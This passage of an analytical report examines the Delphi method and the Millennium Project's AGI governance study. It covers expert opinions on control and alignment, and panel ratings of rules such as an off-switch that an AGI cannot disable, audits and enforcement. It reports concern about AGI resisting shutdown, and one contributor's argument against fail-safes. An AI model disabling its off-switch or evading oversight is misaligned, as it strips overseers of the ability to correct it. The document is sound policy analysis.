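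Rowe and Wright also noted that laboratory Delphis differed from real ones in the panel's expertise and the feedback it received. They thought a Delphi run to the ideal specification might do better. That is plausible, but it does not help anyone judge a particular study, especially as *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique* (1999) reported that few studies had tested the method's validity and that these often left out the relevant conditions.

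Real-Time Delphi has had fewer tests. One of its first uses was a Millennium Project study for a set of energy scenarios. In *Energy forecasts using a “Roundless” approach to running a Delphi study*, Gordon (2007) judged the information from that study as rich as the slower, conventional method would have given. However, Gordon had invented the technique, and he was judging richness rather than accuracy. *Validating an innovative real-time Delphi approach* (Gnatzy, Warth and colleagues, 2011) compared the real-time and conventional versions more formally and found no significant difference in the overall results. A later comparison by Quirke and colleagues also found none, but it did find signs that people in the real-time version revised their answers less often and, when they did, moved more towards the group's average. These comparisons show that the real-time version is a reasonable substitute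 for the conventional one, but not that either predicts the future accurately.

Use of Delphi has grown much faster than the evidence for it. RealKM's *Generating evidence using the Delphi method* (2023) reports about 20,000 articles that used or discussed the method, a third of them published between 2020 and mid-2022. Nearly two-thirds of the articles were in medical journals. Medical researchers often use Delphi to agree on a definition or a guideline, and a definition of back pain, for example, can't be checked against later events.

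### Forecasts, ideas and ratings

How far to trust a Delphi study's results depends on whether the organisers asked for a forecast, a list of ideas, or a rating of policies. A single questionnaire often combines all three.

Only the forecasts in a Delphi study can be checked against events. Gordon himself judged that they are probably "no more accurate" than any expert's.

Even a good forecast may change the event. Gordon and Helmer dealt with this objection mathematically. Let $f(x)$ be the probability of an event after the public has heard the panel put it at $x$. If the forecast encourages the event, $f$ rises with $x$; if it prompts people to prevent the event, $f$ falls. As long as $f$ has no jumps, there is always some $x_0$ for which

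$$f(x_0)=x_0$$

and a panel that announces $x_0$ will still be right after the announcement. For example, if $f(x)=0.6-0.5x$, the consistent forecast is 0.4. This proves that such a number exists, though not that a panel could find it. The Project has a particular interest in the falling case, since it hopes that its warnings about ungoverned AGI will help to prevent what they describe.

A list of ideas should be judged differently, by whether the panel thought of something useful that others had missed. Agreement hardly matters, because a suggestion from one eccentric can be worth more than one from twenty people. The 1964 war panel proposed 42 measures for preventing war, and Gordon and Helmer were struck that none was significantly new. Gordon thought the method worked best for this kind of task, and he knew of no better way to collect and combine opinions about what might be possible.

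Policy ratings, which make up much of the AGI survey, are the easiest results to read too much into, because they look like measurements. A rating of 8 out of 10 for effectiveness combines a prediction about what the policy would do with a judgement about what is worth having. Gordon notes that the prediction and the judgement may require different experts. An expert on how a machine works may know little about politics or about what other people value.

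Ratings also depend on who is on the panel. The war panel listed measures in rough order of desirability, starting with a build-up of Western conventional forces. A panel in Moscow would presumably have put a different measure first. Testing such a rating properly would mean adopting the policy and estimating what would have happened without it.

The way a Delphi study summarises its answers can affect the result as much as the choice of panellists. Gordon and Helmer asked how far the favoured measures, pursued vigorously, would reduce the chance of war within ten years. The panel's median estimate of that chance fell by 75%, but the median of the panellists' individual reductions was only 25%. Both figures come from the same answers, and a campaigner would have reason to report the larger one.

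### What can go wrong, and what helps

Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen. It's a particular risk in a real-time study, because the first few people to answer set the number that everyone else sees. Suppose Cal, whose view is 40, is the third of the five to look at the question about electric cars. The median on his screen is 25 if Ann and Ben answered before him, but 75 if Dee and Eve did. Steiner acknowledges in *Modifying the Delphi method with continuous real-time data analysis* that people who join at different times respond to different group figures. His software lets organisers hide the results until a set number of people have answered. A stricter remedy would be to hide the group's figures from each person until they have answered, and to publish the first answers beside the final ones.

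Software can also add pressure. The European Commission's *Delphi Guide* describes a survey tool that lets organisers flag answers far from the median. Participants whose answers are flagged see a red warning icon and a request to change the answer or explain it. Asking for reasons is central to Delphi, but this tool doesn't ask participants near the median for theirs. Gordon concedes that people without strong opinions may change their answers to avoid writing an explanation. One simple fix would be to ask everyone for a reason.

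Dropout can look like agreement. If Ann and Eve leave the study after their first answers, the full range falls from 60 points to 40 although nobody has changed their mind. According to OTexts' *The Delphi method*, people are more likely to leave as the rounds go on, and two or three rounds are usually enough. Gordon and Helmer blamed some of their dropout on the long gaps between questionnaires and suggested contracts with the panellists. The war panel's estimates fell between June 1963 and January 1964, but its membership had also changed, so they looked separately at the people who had answered both times. Opinion had really shifted in this group, since nobody had raised their estimate of the chance of war within ten years and the median cut was a fifth of the original figure.

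Organisers often find experts by asking other experts, which is quick but tends to recruit people who know and agree with one another. Gordon recommends drawing up a grid of the skills the study needs and checking that the nominees cover them. He also suggests advertising for participants and asking professors to name bright students. Panellists with different skills may still all hold the same opinion, so the grid for a policy study should also include the main positions in the dispute. The Project's Nodes recruit from many countries, but people from different countries can still share an outlook, particularly if they all chose to join a futures network.

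The organisers have more power than anyone else in a Delphi. They write the questions, decide which items to keep and summarise the panellists' reasons. In 1964, after the second round, the science panel still disagreed on 39 of its 49 items, and the organisers chose 17 of these for further study at their own discretion. They also admitted that many of their questions, perhaps most, were ambiguous. Gordon advises trying the questionnaire on a small group first and asking those people what they thought each question meant. He warns against combining two questions in one, such as asking when bicycles will be mostly plastic and used for city transport. Where the wording might push people towards an answer, he suggests testing two versions and comparing the results.

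Outside readers need to see a Delphi study's questions to judge its results. Gordon and Helmer reprinted the relevant parts of all 24 questionnaires in an appendix, so readers can check how a question's wording changed between rounds.

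## What did the 55 AI thinkers say about governing AGI?

The Millennium Project began its AGI study by collecting opinions rather than running a Delphi survey. In August 2023 it published the views of 55 people on 22 questions, arranged by question. Nobody rated the answers or counted how many people agreed, so the report is best read as a collection of arguments. The contributors disagree about nearly everything, including whether governments should regulate AGI at all.

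### Who was on the list

The Project's steering committee wrote the questions after reviewing articles, conference proceedings and online material. About nine closely follow questions in the paper Glenn had written for the European Commission six months earlier, so he had settled much of the agenda in advance. The committee asked what enforcement powers would make an international AGI treaty effective without asking whether a treaty was a good idea, though it did invite people to name the risks of governing AGI.

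Contributors chose which questions to answer. Some gave interviews and some wrote their answers, while the Project took others' views from their online statements. In slides for a November 2023 meeting, the Millennium Project said it had interviewed about 25 people and "documented" another 30, apparently mostly from public statements. Being listed therefore does not mean that a person took part in the study or endorses its conclusions.

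Readers cannot reliably tell the two groups apart. The list marks only Sam Altman's entry as coming from YouTube and a company blog, though links to videos beside the words of Elon Musk and the philosopher Nick Bostrom are a clue. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, is on the list but has no answers in the report.

The Project's descriptions of this work have become less careful over time. Glenn's *Invitation to participate in AGI global governance real time* (2023) correctly referred to "personal interviews and statements". The Millennium Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) said the questions had been "submitted to" all 55. SAFN's *New Book Addresses Critical Challenges of Governing Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025), which publicized Glenn's book, promised "input" from Musk, Altman and Bill Gates. In August 2026 the Millennium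 Project wrote of "interviews with 55 leading AI thinkers", although by its own count it had not interviewed all 55.

More than half of the 55 worked in the United States. The list includes heads of AI companies, senior academics such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two UN officials, a science-fiction writer and a doctoral student. Six contributors worked at Chinese organisations and two at Russian ones. Three of those six and both of those at Russian organisations were anonymous, as was a retired existential-risk specialist from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The list includes no African or Latin American institutions. When Finnish futurists discussed the Millennium Project study that September, they objected that the sample was heavily male and mostly American or Chinese.

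The Dubai Future Foundation supported the work, and the Future of Life Institute gave "general support", according to *Global cooperation urgently needed to govern risks of advanced AI* in the Journal of Cyber Policy. Two of the 55, Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, were listed under the institute's name. Paul Werbos, a retired programme director at the US National Science Foundation, was both a contributor and a member of the study team. Another team member edited a magazine for SingularityNET, an AI platform whose chief executive, Ben Goertzel, answered more questions than anyone else. The 55 were therefore not an independent sample, though the overlaps don't show that anyone slanted the report, since these people disagree with one another.

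### The 22 questions

The table shortens the questions and groups them by subject. The number in brackets is how many people's answers the report prints.

| Theme | Questions |
|---|---|
| Trajectories, initial conditions and values | 1. How might today's AI lead to AGI? (31) 2. What could go wrong without good governance? (29) 3. Which initial conditions would prevent a harmful ASI? (20) 4. Which values does AGI need beyond existing AI principles? (13) 5. Which values should come first? (7) 10. Should AGIs have rights? (11) |
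| Control of advanced systems | 6. How can developers achieve alignment? (18) 17. How would continuous audits deal with values? (5) 19. How can governance correct unforeseen actions? (7) 20. How will quantum computing affect control? (6) |
| Races and agreements | 7. How can rivals cooperate? (15) 8. What models of governance are there? (15) 11. How can governance stay flexible? (8) 12. What trials could inform a treaty? (7) 14. Who is doing the best work on this? (4) 21. How can agreements prevent an arms race? (12) |
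| Enforcement | 15. What powers would a treaty need? (7) 16. How can states keep AGI from criminals and terrorists? (10) 18. What could disrupt enforcement? (5) |
| Concentration of power and side effects | 9. What are the risks of governing AGI? (6) 13. How can treaties prevent centralised power? (5) |
| Anything else | 22. What other issues matter? (7) |

The questions about treaties drew far fewer answers than the questions about technology, and few of those answers came from famous people. Gates has only one paragraph in the report, arguing against a pause. Altman appears under two questions and Musk under three, but none of these men appears under the questions on cooperation between rivals, models of governance or enforcement powers. Goertzel, who answered 21 questions, and the retired OECD specialist, who answered 19, disagree on most of the issues that matter for a treaty.

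### Initial conditions and values

Estimates of when AGI would arrive differed by decades. Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell, thought AI could progress enough to become general by 2025. Russell expected that finding the missing ideas would take at least a decade, and that making them work at scale would take perhaps another. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had recently cut his estimate from 20–50 years to 20 or less. Greg Brockman spoke of an "AGI era" in September 2026, much closer to Selman's date than to Russell's.

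Contributors also disagreed about how to make the first AGIs safe. Russell wanted proof that a system would stay beneficial as it became more capable. If that was too difficult, he would restrict AI to forms that allow such proofs, such as systems that only answer yes or no, using sound logical or probabilistic reasoning.

Hinton trusted experiments more and thought developers should run many small ones while a system was still under control, because anyone who has written a program knows how quickly testing exposes false beliefs about it. Altman also favoured releasing weaker systems and learning from them. This works as long as early mistakes are survivable, but Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, warned that developers might be unable to fix the consequences afterwards.

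Goertzel thought lists of values were mostly public relations. He argued that ChatGPT could already describe what an ethical person would do, so what mattered was who controlled an AI and what experience it had. An AI that "grew up" teaching children might turn out better than one that grew up spying and killing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accepted that a superintelligence would know what people want, but thought the entire difficulty was getting it to care. His point weakens Goertzel's argument about ChatGPT, since a con artist can also describe honest behaviour. It doesn't weaken Goertzel's separate worry that governments and companies will give AI bad goals on purpose.

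David Kelley, of the AGI Lab, opposed all fail-safe mechanisms because people could use them to enslave an AGI. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, thought the idea of rights for AI was ridiculous, since a Tamagotchi can act as if it suffers. Goertzel would grant rights to AIs able to enter a social contract, but he saw a problem with letting them vote in elections, because AIs can copy themselves and would soon outnumber human voters. He suggested separate votes on human and AI matters, with some joint method for deciding everything else.

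### Can people control something smarter than themselves?

Alignment means getting an AI to pursue what people actually want. Altman thought alignment was almost impossible to maintain as a system becomes superintelligent, and concluded that researchers had to discover new techniques. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor working at Google, hoped that weaker AIs could help people align stronger ones. Connor Leahy, who ran the alignment company Conjecture, aimed more modestly for a system whose limits he could know before he switched it on.

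Russell thought perfect alignment was both unachievable and unnecessary. He argued that a machine that is uncertain about human preferences will ask permission before doing anything potentially harmful and will let people switch it off. This safeguard works only if developers build in the uncertainty and it survives as the system learns or rewrites itself.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, compared the problem to company law. He argued that societies already have practice setting objectives for powerful entities made up of many people. Yudkowsky replied that AGIs would act much faster than regulators, coordinate better than companies ever have, and be smarter than people in a way that makes the comparison useless. Companies also consist of people, who mostly share ordinary human scruples and whom a court can punish. LeCun's analogy shows that people can govern something more capable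 than any individual, but it doesn't show that they could still do so if it weren't made up of people.

Domingos worried more about incompetent AI, which was already making bad decisions about people's lives. He wanted to make AI more intelligent, arguing that "Smart AI is safe AI." Greater intelligence would reduce mistakes, but it would make a system with the wrong objective more dangerous.

The thinkers also had a narrower disagreement about audits. Francesca Rossi, who led IBM's work on AI ethics, wanted auditors to examine how people use AI systems and to leave research alone, because research might reveal how to achieve alignment. Goertzel saw no serious technical obstacle to auditing a system continuously as it changes, and his company was working on it. Rossi's approach suits software that does nothing until a customer installs it, but it would come too late for a system that could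 cause harm while still in the laboratory.

### Races between countries and companies

Bengio thought agreement between rivals was possible. The nuclear powers had negotiated treaties during the Cold War because each side might lose more by staying out, and he expected China to negotiate too. An anonymous member of the Russian Academy of Sciences disagreed, arguing that the United States and China would do anything to keep their lead and that no treaty could stop a competition rooted in human biology.

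The nuclear treaties are evidence against the claim about biology, but they do not show that an AGI treaty would work, because governments already knew what a nuclear weapon could do. Russell argued that nobody gains by winning an AGI race unless safety is assured everywhere. A government that doubts the danger has no reason to accept this, which may be why the retired OECD specialist put shared evidence about the risk first among ten suggested steps.

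Russell, the psychologist Gary Marcus and Yudong Yang of Alibaba favoured something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors nuclear programmes. Lambert Hogenhout, head of data analytics at the UN Secretariat, thought such an agency might do some good, but said AI would be harder to oversee than atomic bombs. The bombs already existed when states set up the IAEA, and they required rare materials and specialised equipment. AI was still changing, researchers published their methods openly, and no clear line separated harmless uses from dangerous ones.

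Irakli Beridze, who led the AI centre at a UN crime research institute, wanted companies to take part in the negotiations, as the chemical industry had for the Chemical Weapons Convention. An anonymous Chinese contributor proposed giving the big technology companies the same rights as governments. That would reflect who builds AI, but it would also give the companies a large say in the rules that bind them.

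### Force, and limits on research

The retired OECD specialist made the most extreme proposals on enforcement, arguing that most international regimes can tolerate some cheating but a single uncontrolled superintelligence could end humanity. Enforcement would therefore need "ultimate and absolute" powers, including the right to invade a country and replace its leaders, though only as far as necessary. States would also need military and surveillance capabilities, with safeguards against abuse.

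Goertzel agreed that real control of AGI would take something this drastic, and thought that was a reason not to attempt it. Computers are everywhere, and each advance reduces the number needed to reach a given level of intelligence, so global control would require what he called "1984-style fascist enforcement". Other contributors suggested milder measures. Yang listed inspections, fines and sanctions, and an anonymous contributor from a Chinese foreign-policy institute proposed international criminal law and Interpol.

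Invasion would also be hard to carry out against the two countries most likely to build AGI, the United States and China, because both have nuclear weapons. For rival powers like these, the OECD specialist mainly proposed trust-building gestures and appealing to their shared interest in keeping advanced AI from spreading.

Several contributors wanted to limit research. Tallinn supported a six-month pause on work beyond GPT-4, OpenAI's most advanced model at the time, partly because it would show whether the laboratories could pause at all. He also discussed capping the number of calculations developers may use for an opaque system. Inspectors could measure and audit that number. Yudkowsky, who said he had tried for ten years to solve alignment and given up, wanted developers to stop.

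The OECD specialist said that if nobody could make ASI safe, governments might need to halt AI development for 10 to 20 years. As the means of building ASI became more common, they might have to ban large data centres, then powerful computers, and conceivably destroy almost all computing capacity. The specialist conceded that this would probably bring down modern civilisation unless people had time to prepare for life without digital technology.

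Gates objected that if the "good guys" pause and others don't, the good guys only hurt themselves. This is a strong argument against a pause by one country or company, but it does not apply to a pause that binds everybody. Rossi's objection, that stopping research also stops work on alignment, applies to both. Tallinn's cap would partly address this, because researchers could still study smaller systems. Javier Del Ser, a Spanish AI researcher, wanted supervisors to set legal and ethical boundaries for research without pausing it.

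### Who would hold the power?

Only five people answered the question about how treaties could prevent centralised power, but concern about such power appears throughout the report. Domingos called AI "the ultimate tool of the dictator", because it watches everyone and never questions an order. The Russian Academy contributor feared that global rules would quietly protect whichever country was already ahead. Goertzel expected large companies to capture the regulators and shut out everyone else.

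His remedy was to develop AGI the way programmers developed Linux, as an open network that anyone may join. Criminals would use it too, but he believed that good people outnumber them. The argument depends on defence being roughly as easy as attack. Being outnumbered would not stop a small group that could do irreversible damage. Tegmark made a similar point by observing that shops do not sell hand grenades.

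The OECD specialist also saw a danger of tyranny, and said the greatest risk of governing AGI was probably a global regime that somebody could take over. To guard against this, they suggested checks and balances and a mandate limited to preventing extinction. But they also thought a global surveillance dictatorship "arguably preferable to extinction", a trade-off Goertzel would presumably reject.

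The Russian Academy contributor listed open-source models, open data and shared computing among the things that would make AGI rules harder to enforce. Spreading the technology widely makes it harder for one government or company to dominate, but it also means inspectors would have to check many more places.

### From answers to proposals

Early summaries of the report differed considerably. The Millennium Project's *Global cooperation urgently needed to govern risks of advanced AI* (2023) listed among its "key findings" possible limits on research, as well as enforcement powers "potentially including military capabilities". The military suggestion came almost entirely from one anonymous person, although a Chinese contributor also mentioned force as a response to serious misuse. A month later, two researchers at the Finland Futures Research Centre presented the report to colleagues and said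 that "many of the respondents" wanted regulation to cover only the use of AGI, not its development.

The press release also altered a quotation. In the report, OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever thinks "next token prediction", the method of training a model to predict the next piece of text, could surpass human intelligence. In the release, he thinks "the next advance" could do so, which changes a claim about a technique into a claim that superhuman AI might be one step away.

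The Project's staff then turned the material into proposals for its 2023 Delphi. They did not publish a record of how they chose the proposals, but some are easy to trace. Goertzel's wish for an AGI with "rich self-reflective and compassionate capability" became a recommendation in almost the same words. Beridze's advice to study how the nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties verify compliance also became a recommendation, but it omitted his warning that all three have major drawbacks as models for AI.

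Many of the other proposals were Glenn's own. In his February paper, he had already proposed the off-switch, the flight-recorder log, the ban on subliminal manipulation, and the requirement that AGI be able to distinguish how people act from how they should act. All four reappear in the recommendations that the Millennium Project drew from the Delphi.

Glenn's paper suggested a command that would pause an AGI after a questionable action and trace the decision behind it, and warned that the resulting patches could build up and cause anomalies of their own. The Phase 1 report prints two answers by ChatGPT, which is not among the 55. One repeats Glenn's proposal and warning in nearly the same language, presumably because somebody had included Glenn's text in the prompt. The answer also described a system that would pause an AGI and determine "why and how" it had failed, and Phase 2 later included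 a recommendation with very similar wording.

The models of governance changed more. The Millennium Project's *Transition from Artificial Narrow (ANI) to Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Governance* (2023) lists the seven models Glenn started with, with a short verdict on each. He thought an IAEA-like body would be too static, and that a TransInstitution could be the most effective but would be the hardest to establish. A TransInstitution is his term for a body of governments, companies, NGOs, universities and international organisations in which none has a majority.

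The Delphi offered five models. The first was a TransInstitution working with narrow AI systems, and the second was a UN agency for AGI that would share some functions with existing UN bodies and the World Trade Organization. The third followed Goertzel's idea of an AGI that nobody owns. The fourth would put the most powerful chips in a few internationally supervised centres. The November slides credit this idea to Yudkowsky, but it is not among his Phase 1 answers. The fifth was a UN agency with separate divisions for narrow AI and AGI. Russell, Marcus and Yang had supported an IAEA-like body, but the Delphi did not offer one under that name.

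The proposals for a general pause on AI and for military enforcement do not appear in the Phase 2 summary of recommendations, where the toughest measure is to intercept the chips and electricity of "serious repeat offenders". The Delphi's first six questions covered only nonmilitary AGI, which left out the autonomous soldiers that worried Hinton and the limits on military AI that Yang had wanted in a treaty.

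## Which rules and institutions did the 2023 international panel favour?

The Project put its proposals to a larger and more varied group in the second phase of its study, a Real-Time Delphi that ran from 15 November to 31 December 2023. Participants rated 41 possible rules for AGI and five ways to organise its governance. They gave their highest ratings to limits on the AGI, above all a rule that it must not be able to disable its human-controlled off-switch. They were much less enthusiastic about the institutions. The most popular of the five, the TransInstitution, was supported by just over half of the people who rated it, a majority of one.

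### Who took part

The public invitation, The Millennium Project's *AGI global governance Real-Time Delphi* (2023), asked for AGI specialists, international lawyers with UN experience, ethicists, social scientists, futurists and politicians, especially politicians about to write their own countries' AI laws. The organisers thought nobody would trust a governance system designed by AI experts alone. Nodes around the world recruited most of the panel, along with the Project's other contacts. Participants could skip any question.

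338 people from 65 countries signed in and left 2,109 answers, counting both ratings and comments. Of those who gave their gender, 76% were men.

The number who answered any questions is less certain. The Millennium Project gives it as 229, but also says that 113 of the 338 people who signed in gave no answers, which leaves 225. Later figures differ more. The Millennium Project's *Future AI* (2026) refers to a survey of 335 people from 65 countries, and the Millennium Project says on its website that 335 people assessed the rules and models. That is close to the number who signed in, so it must include about 110 people who never answered. Glenn's *Why AGI Should be the World's Top Priority* (2025) gives the panel as 299 people from 47 countries. The original report lists about 215 participants, with addresses in 47 countries, so 299 may be a misprint for 229. No institution received more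 than 190 ratings.

Of the group, 39% were in Europe, 22% in North America, 19% in Latin America, 17% in Asia and 3% in Africa. These percentages fit a total of 306 people, so they probably describe those who signed in rather than those who answered. Latin America was better represented than in Phase 1, which had listed no institutions from there or from Africa. But only four of the named participants gave an African address.

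The list also shows signs of recruitment through Nodes. Twelve of the named participants came from Bulgaria and seven from the United Kingdom, where Google DeepMind is based. Nobody on the list gave OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic or Meta as an employer. Five contributors to Phase 1 returned, including Stuart Russell. Six people, including Glenn and Gordon, gave the Millennium Project as their affiliation, so some of the organisers were rating their own proposals. Six people out of 180 can change a result by about three percentage points, a small amount but more than the TransInstitution's majority.

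The publisher of Glenn's 2025 book misstates both the panel's size and its expertise when it advertises the latest thinking of "300 AGI experts". The participants' affiliations include a planetarium in Pamplona, the Icelandic parliament, a clean-water institute and a former energy minister's university. The panel was deliberately broad, which is reasonable for questions about what a society should allow but less helpful for questions about what software can do, such as whether an AGI could contain a reliable audit program.

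Participants may also have had different kinds of AGI in mind. The invitation defined AGI by its ability to solve new problems as well as or better than people can, but left out the part of the study's definition about editing its own code. A rule on self-improvement matters far more for an AGI that can also do that.

### What a rating of 9 or 10 means

Six questions listed the 41 rules and left space for other suggestions. Participants rated each rule on a scale up to 10. A rule's score is the percentage of its raters who gave it a 9 or a 10, and the Project ranked the rules by this score.

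This measure is simple, but it treats an 8 the same as a 2. Suppose 40% of raters give one rule a 9 and the rest give it an 8, while half the raters give a second rule a 9 and the other half give it a 2. The second rule scores 50% with an average of 5.5, and the first scores only 40% with an average of 8.4. The 2024 report has no averages or full distributions for the rules, so readers cannot tell whether people disliked a low-scoring rule or just liked it a little less than the others.

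The comments suggest that the ratings combine how good a rule would be, how practical it is, and at least once what effect the rater hoped the score would have. One participant liked the idea of UN software inside every AGI but gave it a 7 because it seemed unrealistic. In another comment, the rater called unannounced inspections and UN access to code sound concepts but gave them 8s, doubting that the UN could carry them out. The Project's measure counts all of these scores as a failure to support the rule. One participant gave a 10 to watching for signs of superintelligence mainly to make discussion of the subject more likely.

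The report also omits how many people rated each rule. The questions about institutions account for 920 of the 2,109 answers, which leaves 1,189 for the rules and written comments. If each rating of a rule counted as a separate answer, each rule had at most 29 raters on average. More likely, the software counted each block of seven rules as one answer. That would allow up to 198 people per block, similar to the numbers who rated the institutions.

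### Limits on the machine, and powers over its makers

The table shortens all 41 rules and groups them by subject. The percentages are the shares of raters who gave a 9 or 10.

| Subject | Rules |
|---|---|
| Switching off | An AGI cannot disable the human-controlled off-switch, its own or another AGI's, or prevent human intervention (75%). People and automatic systems can turn it off when it breaks operating rules (70%). It cannot work its own power switch or another AGI's (66%). Developers prove that automatic shutdown works (65%). Built-in software pauses it after an unexpected action and finds out why (55%). |
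| Honesty and treatment of people | It identifies itself as AI, never as a person (74%). It does not use subliminal or psychological manipulation (68%). It cannot alter historical records (66%). It labels its output (60%). Developers show how they prevent deepfakes and disinformation (52%). It helps people develop and does not treat them as commodities (51%). |
| Security and autonomy | Unauthorised people and machines cannot operate or change it (73%). Developers have strong security and vet their staff (59%). They prove safety before they get a licence (57%). The AGI has criteria for when to act alone and when to ask (52%). People supervise self-improvement and self-replication (41%). |
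| Values and judgement | It respects Asimov's three laws of robotics (60%). Developers prove alignment with agreed international principles (50%). Auditors check training material for bias and shared values (49%). The AGI can tell how people act from how they should act (45%). It can explain why it requests an action (41%). It is self-reflective and compassionate (29%). |
| Monitoring and enforcement | Authorities watch for early signs of ASI (59%). Third parties make unannounced inspections (47%). Licensing includes continuous audits (44%). The UN has random access to code (40%). Authorities can intercept the chips and electricity of serious repeat offenders (38%). An independent body like the UN's climate panel monitors compliance (38%). Every AGI contains UN software (33%). Users keep a log (33%). Software links every AGI to national regulators for real-time audits (29%). |
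| Design of the system | It deters AGI arms races (66%). Its managers include AGI experts and ethicists (60%). It requires compliance with a UN convention (57%). It adapts to changes in AGI (56%). It separates AGI clearly from narrow AI (49%). It covers centralised and decentralised AGI (47%). Liability laws are clear (40%). Countries license AGI (39%). AGIs from different countries and companies follow shared protocols (39%). The UN agency learns from the verification of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties (28%). |

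Just over half of the rules scored above 50%, and the median score was 51%. The five rules about switching an AGI off averaged 66%, while the nine about monitoring and enforcement averaged 40%. Eight of the nine highest-scoring rules describe what an AGI must do or must not be able to do. The exception is deterring arms races, which is an aim rather than a method.

Participants supported the aim of deterring an arms race more strongly than the methods. Two-thirds gave it top marks, but only 38% gave them to intercepting chips and electricity, and 28% to learning from the treaties that states already use to check on one another's weapons. Some of this gap comes from the wording, because studying old treaties is preparatory work that few people would call essential even if they thought it sensible. But fewer than half gave top marks to inspections and access to code, which are not preparatory.

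Rules that appear to burden nobody are easy to support. Governments give up little by promising that AGI will have an off-switch, and much more by granting a right to inspect their laboratories. One participant rated the question that included a rule that AGI identify itself as AI higher than the previous two, because its rules were clear and applied strictly to the AGI. But somebody has to check that developers have built the switch, and without the less popular rules on inspection and audits, the more popular ones depend on developers' word.

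Small differences between these scores, such as five points, deserve little attention, because two rules that largely overlap in practice scored 14 points apart. Requiring an AGI to identify itself as AI scored 74%, and requiring its output to be labelled as an AGI's scored 60%. The two rules appeared in different questions, and since anyone could skip a question, different people may have rated them.

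### The arguments over individual rules

The off-switch scored highly but drew practical objections. Turning off an AGI that runs something important could do damage, someone could trigger the switch by mistake, and an attacker could use it as a weapon. One participant suggested switching off separate modules instead of the whole system. Another would let an AGI turn itself off unless it was responsible for critical infrastructure. A third thought it essential to deny an AGI a kill switch for itself or others, because an unexpected shutdown in a health service could kill people.

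Two of the popular rules are also in tension. One forbids an AGI from operating its own power switch, and another requires it to shut down automatically when it breaks the rules. Developers could satisfy both by having a separate program, which the AGI cannot alter, control the switch, but the safety of the arrangement would then depend on that program.

Participants disagreed about whether developers could prove that an AGI was safe or aligned. One thought proof was essential but found "safety" too vague, and proposed starting with red lines, such as a system copying itself or advising terrorists on biological weapons, and requiring formal proofs that a system would not cross them. Another doubted that anyone could say what would count as proof of alignment, since people cannot prove it even about one another. In the most sceptical comment, a participant called provable AGI a fantasy, arguing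 that if a mind's ideas make sense only in its dealings with the world, an auditor cannot judge them by looking inside the machine and can judge only what it does.

That objection would defeat an audit of an AGI's values, but not every built-in safeguard. A program that pauses an AGI whenever it tries to copy itself does not need to interpret the AGI's thoughts, because it responds to an action. The red lines are therefore the more promising of these proposals, though they would miss harm that no single action reveals.

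The flight-recorder log scored only 33%, and the comments partly explain why. One supporter pointed out that the causes of air crashes were much harder to establish before aircraft carried recorders. Critics replied that a log of everything people ask an AGI to do would make violations of privacy possible, and asked who would keep it and which organisation would receive the data. The analogy with aircraft is imperfect because a cockpit recorder captures only a few professionals at work, while this log would cover the public.

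Several participants thought an audit of training material would be unworkable. The material may contain trillions of tokens, the fragments of text from which a language model learns. One participant noted that psychologists have identified 150 or more cognitive biases, and that auditors would first have to agree on which ones were harmful. Companies would also resist handing over data that gave them an advantage. One critic suggested that inspectors test a system's output instead.

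Asimov's laws got top marks from 60% of raters, twice the share for compassion, but the score is hard to take seriously as advice to engineers. In Isaac Asimov's stories, a robot must not harm people, must obey them, and must protect itself, in that order of priority. One participant objected that the laws are a plot device, and that Asimov himself repeatedly showed how inadequate and contradictory they are. They may have scored well because nearly everyone has heard of them.

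The dispute over compassion was partly about language. One participant argued that calling an AGI compassionate treats software as a person, that the word's meaning varies between cultures, and that regulators should replace it with something they can measure. Another saw compassion as both an advantage and a liability, because an AGI that can respond to feelings can also exploit them. There were also questions about what the ban on manipulation should cover. One commenter noted that encouraging people to live healthily is a kind of manipulation too, and another wanted to widen the ban to cover arranging people's circumstances to limit their choices.

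One participant warned that controls on chips and electricity would feed a black market, and another that the UN had no authority to intercept anything. The most constructive alternative was for governments to offer early access to the best chips and research to anyone who volunteered for monitoring. Its proponent argued that compulsory registration would drive developers into hiding. The offer would attract honest developers and put those who stayed secret at a disadvantage. The proponent recognised that it would work only while advanced chips remained scarce and necessary. A government that can make its own advanced chips also has little reason to volunteer.

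### Five institutions, none of them popular

The Project published the full distribution of answers for the five institutions. Panellists rated how effective each one would be. The Project also calculated the combined percentages, and the average is on a scale from 1 ("very low") to 5 ("very high").

| Institution | Very high | High | 50/50 | Low | Very low | Raters | High or very high | Average |
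|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransInstitution working with narrow AIs | 30 | 60 | 54 | 27 | 8 | 179 | 51% | 3.43 |
| UN AGI agency that shares functions with other bodies | 25 | 60 | 54 | 33 | 12 | 184 | 47% | 3.29 |
| Decentralised AGI that nobody owns | 30 | 54 | 57 | 26 | 20 | 187 | 45% | 3.26 |
| Top chips in internationally supervised centres | 25 | 50 | 41 | 41 | 23 | 180 | 42% | 3.07 |
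| UN AI agency with divisions for narrow AI and AGI | 25 | 53 | 63 | 26 | 23 | 190 | 41% | 3.16 |

Participants rated each institution separately and could approve of as many as they liked, so the combined percentages add up to far more than 100.

The TransInstitution's 51% comes from adding two percentages that the Project had already rounded up. The exact figure is 90 out of 179 people, or 50.3%. If one of those 90 had chosen "50/50", no institution would have had a majority.

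Random variation alone could account for the order. With about 180 raters and a share near one half, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{180}}\approx0.073$$

or about seven points either way. The gap between the top and bottom institutions is nine points, and the margin on a difference between two such shares is about ten. This calculation treats the two groups of raters as separate. Many of the same people rated both, so someone with the individual answers could make a more precise comparison, but the report has only totals.

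The formula also assumes that the organisers drew the panel at random from a larger population, but they asked one network's contacts. No formula measures the error this introduces, so the seven-point margin includes only the uncertainty that would remain if they had recruited at random.

The order also depends on the scoring method. If the institutions are ranked by average rating, the supervised computing centres fall to last place and the two-division agency moves up to fourth. A slightly larger share of raters supported the centres than supported the agency, but a much larger share also opposed the centres.

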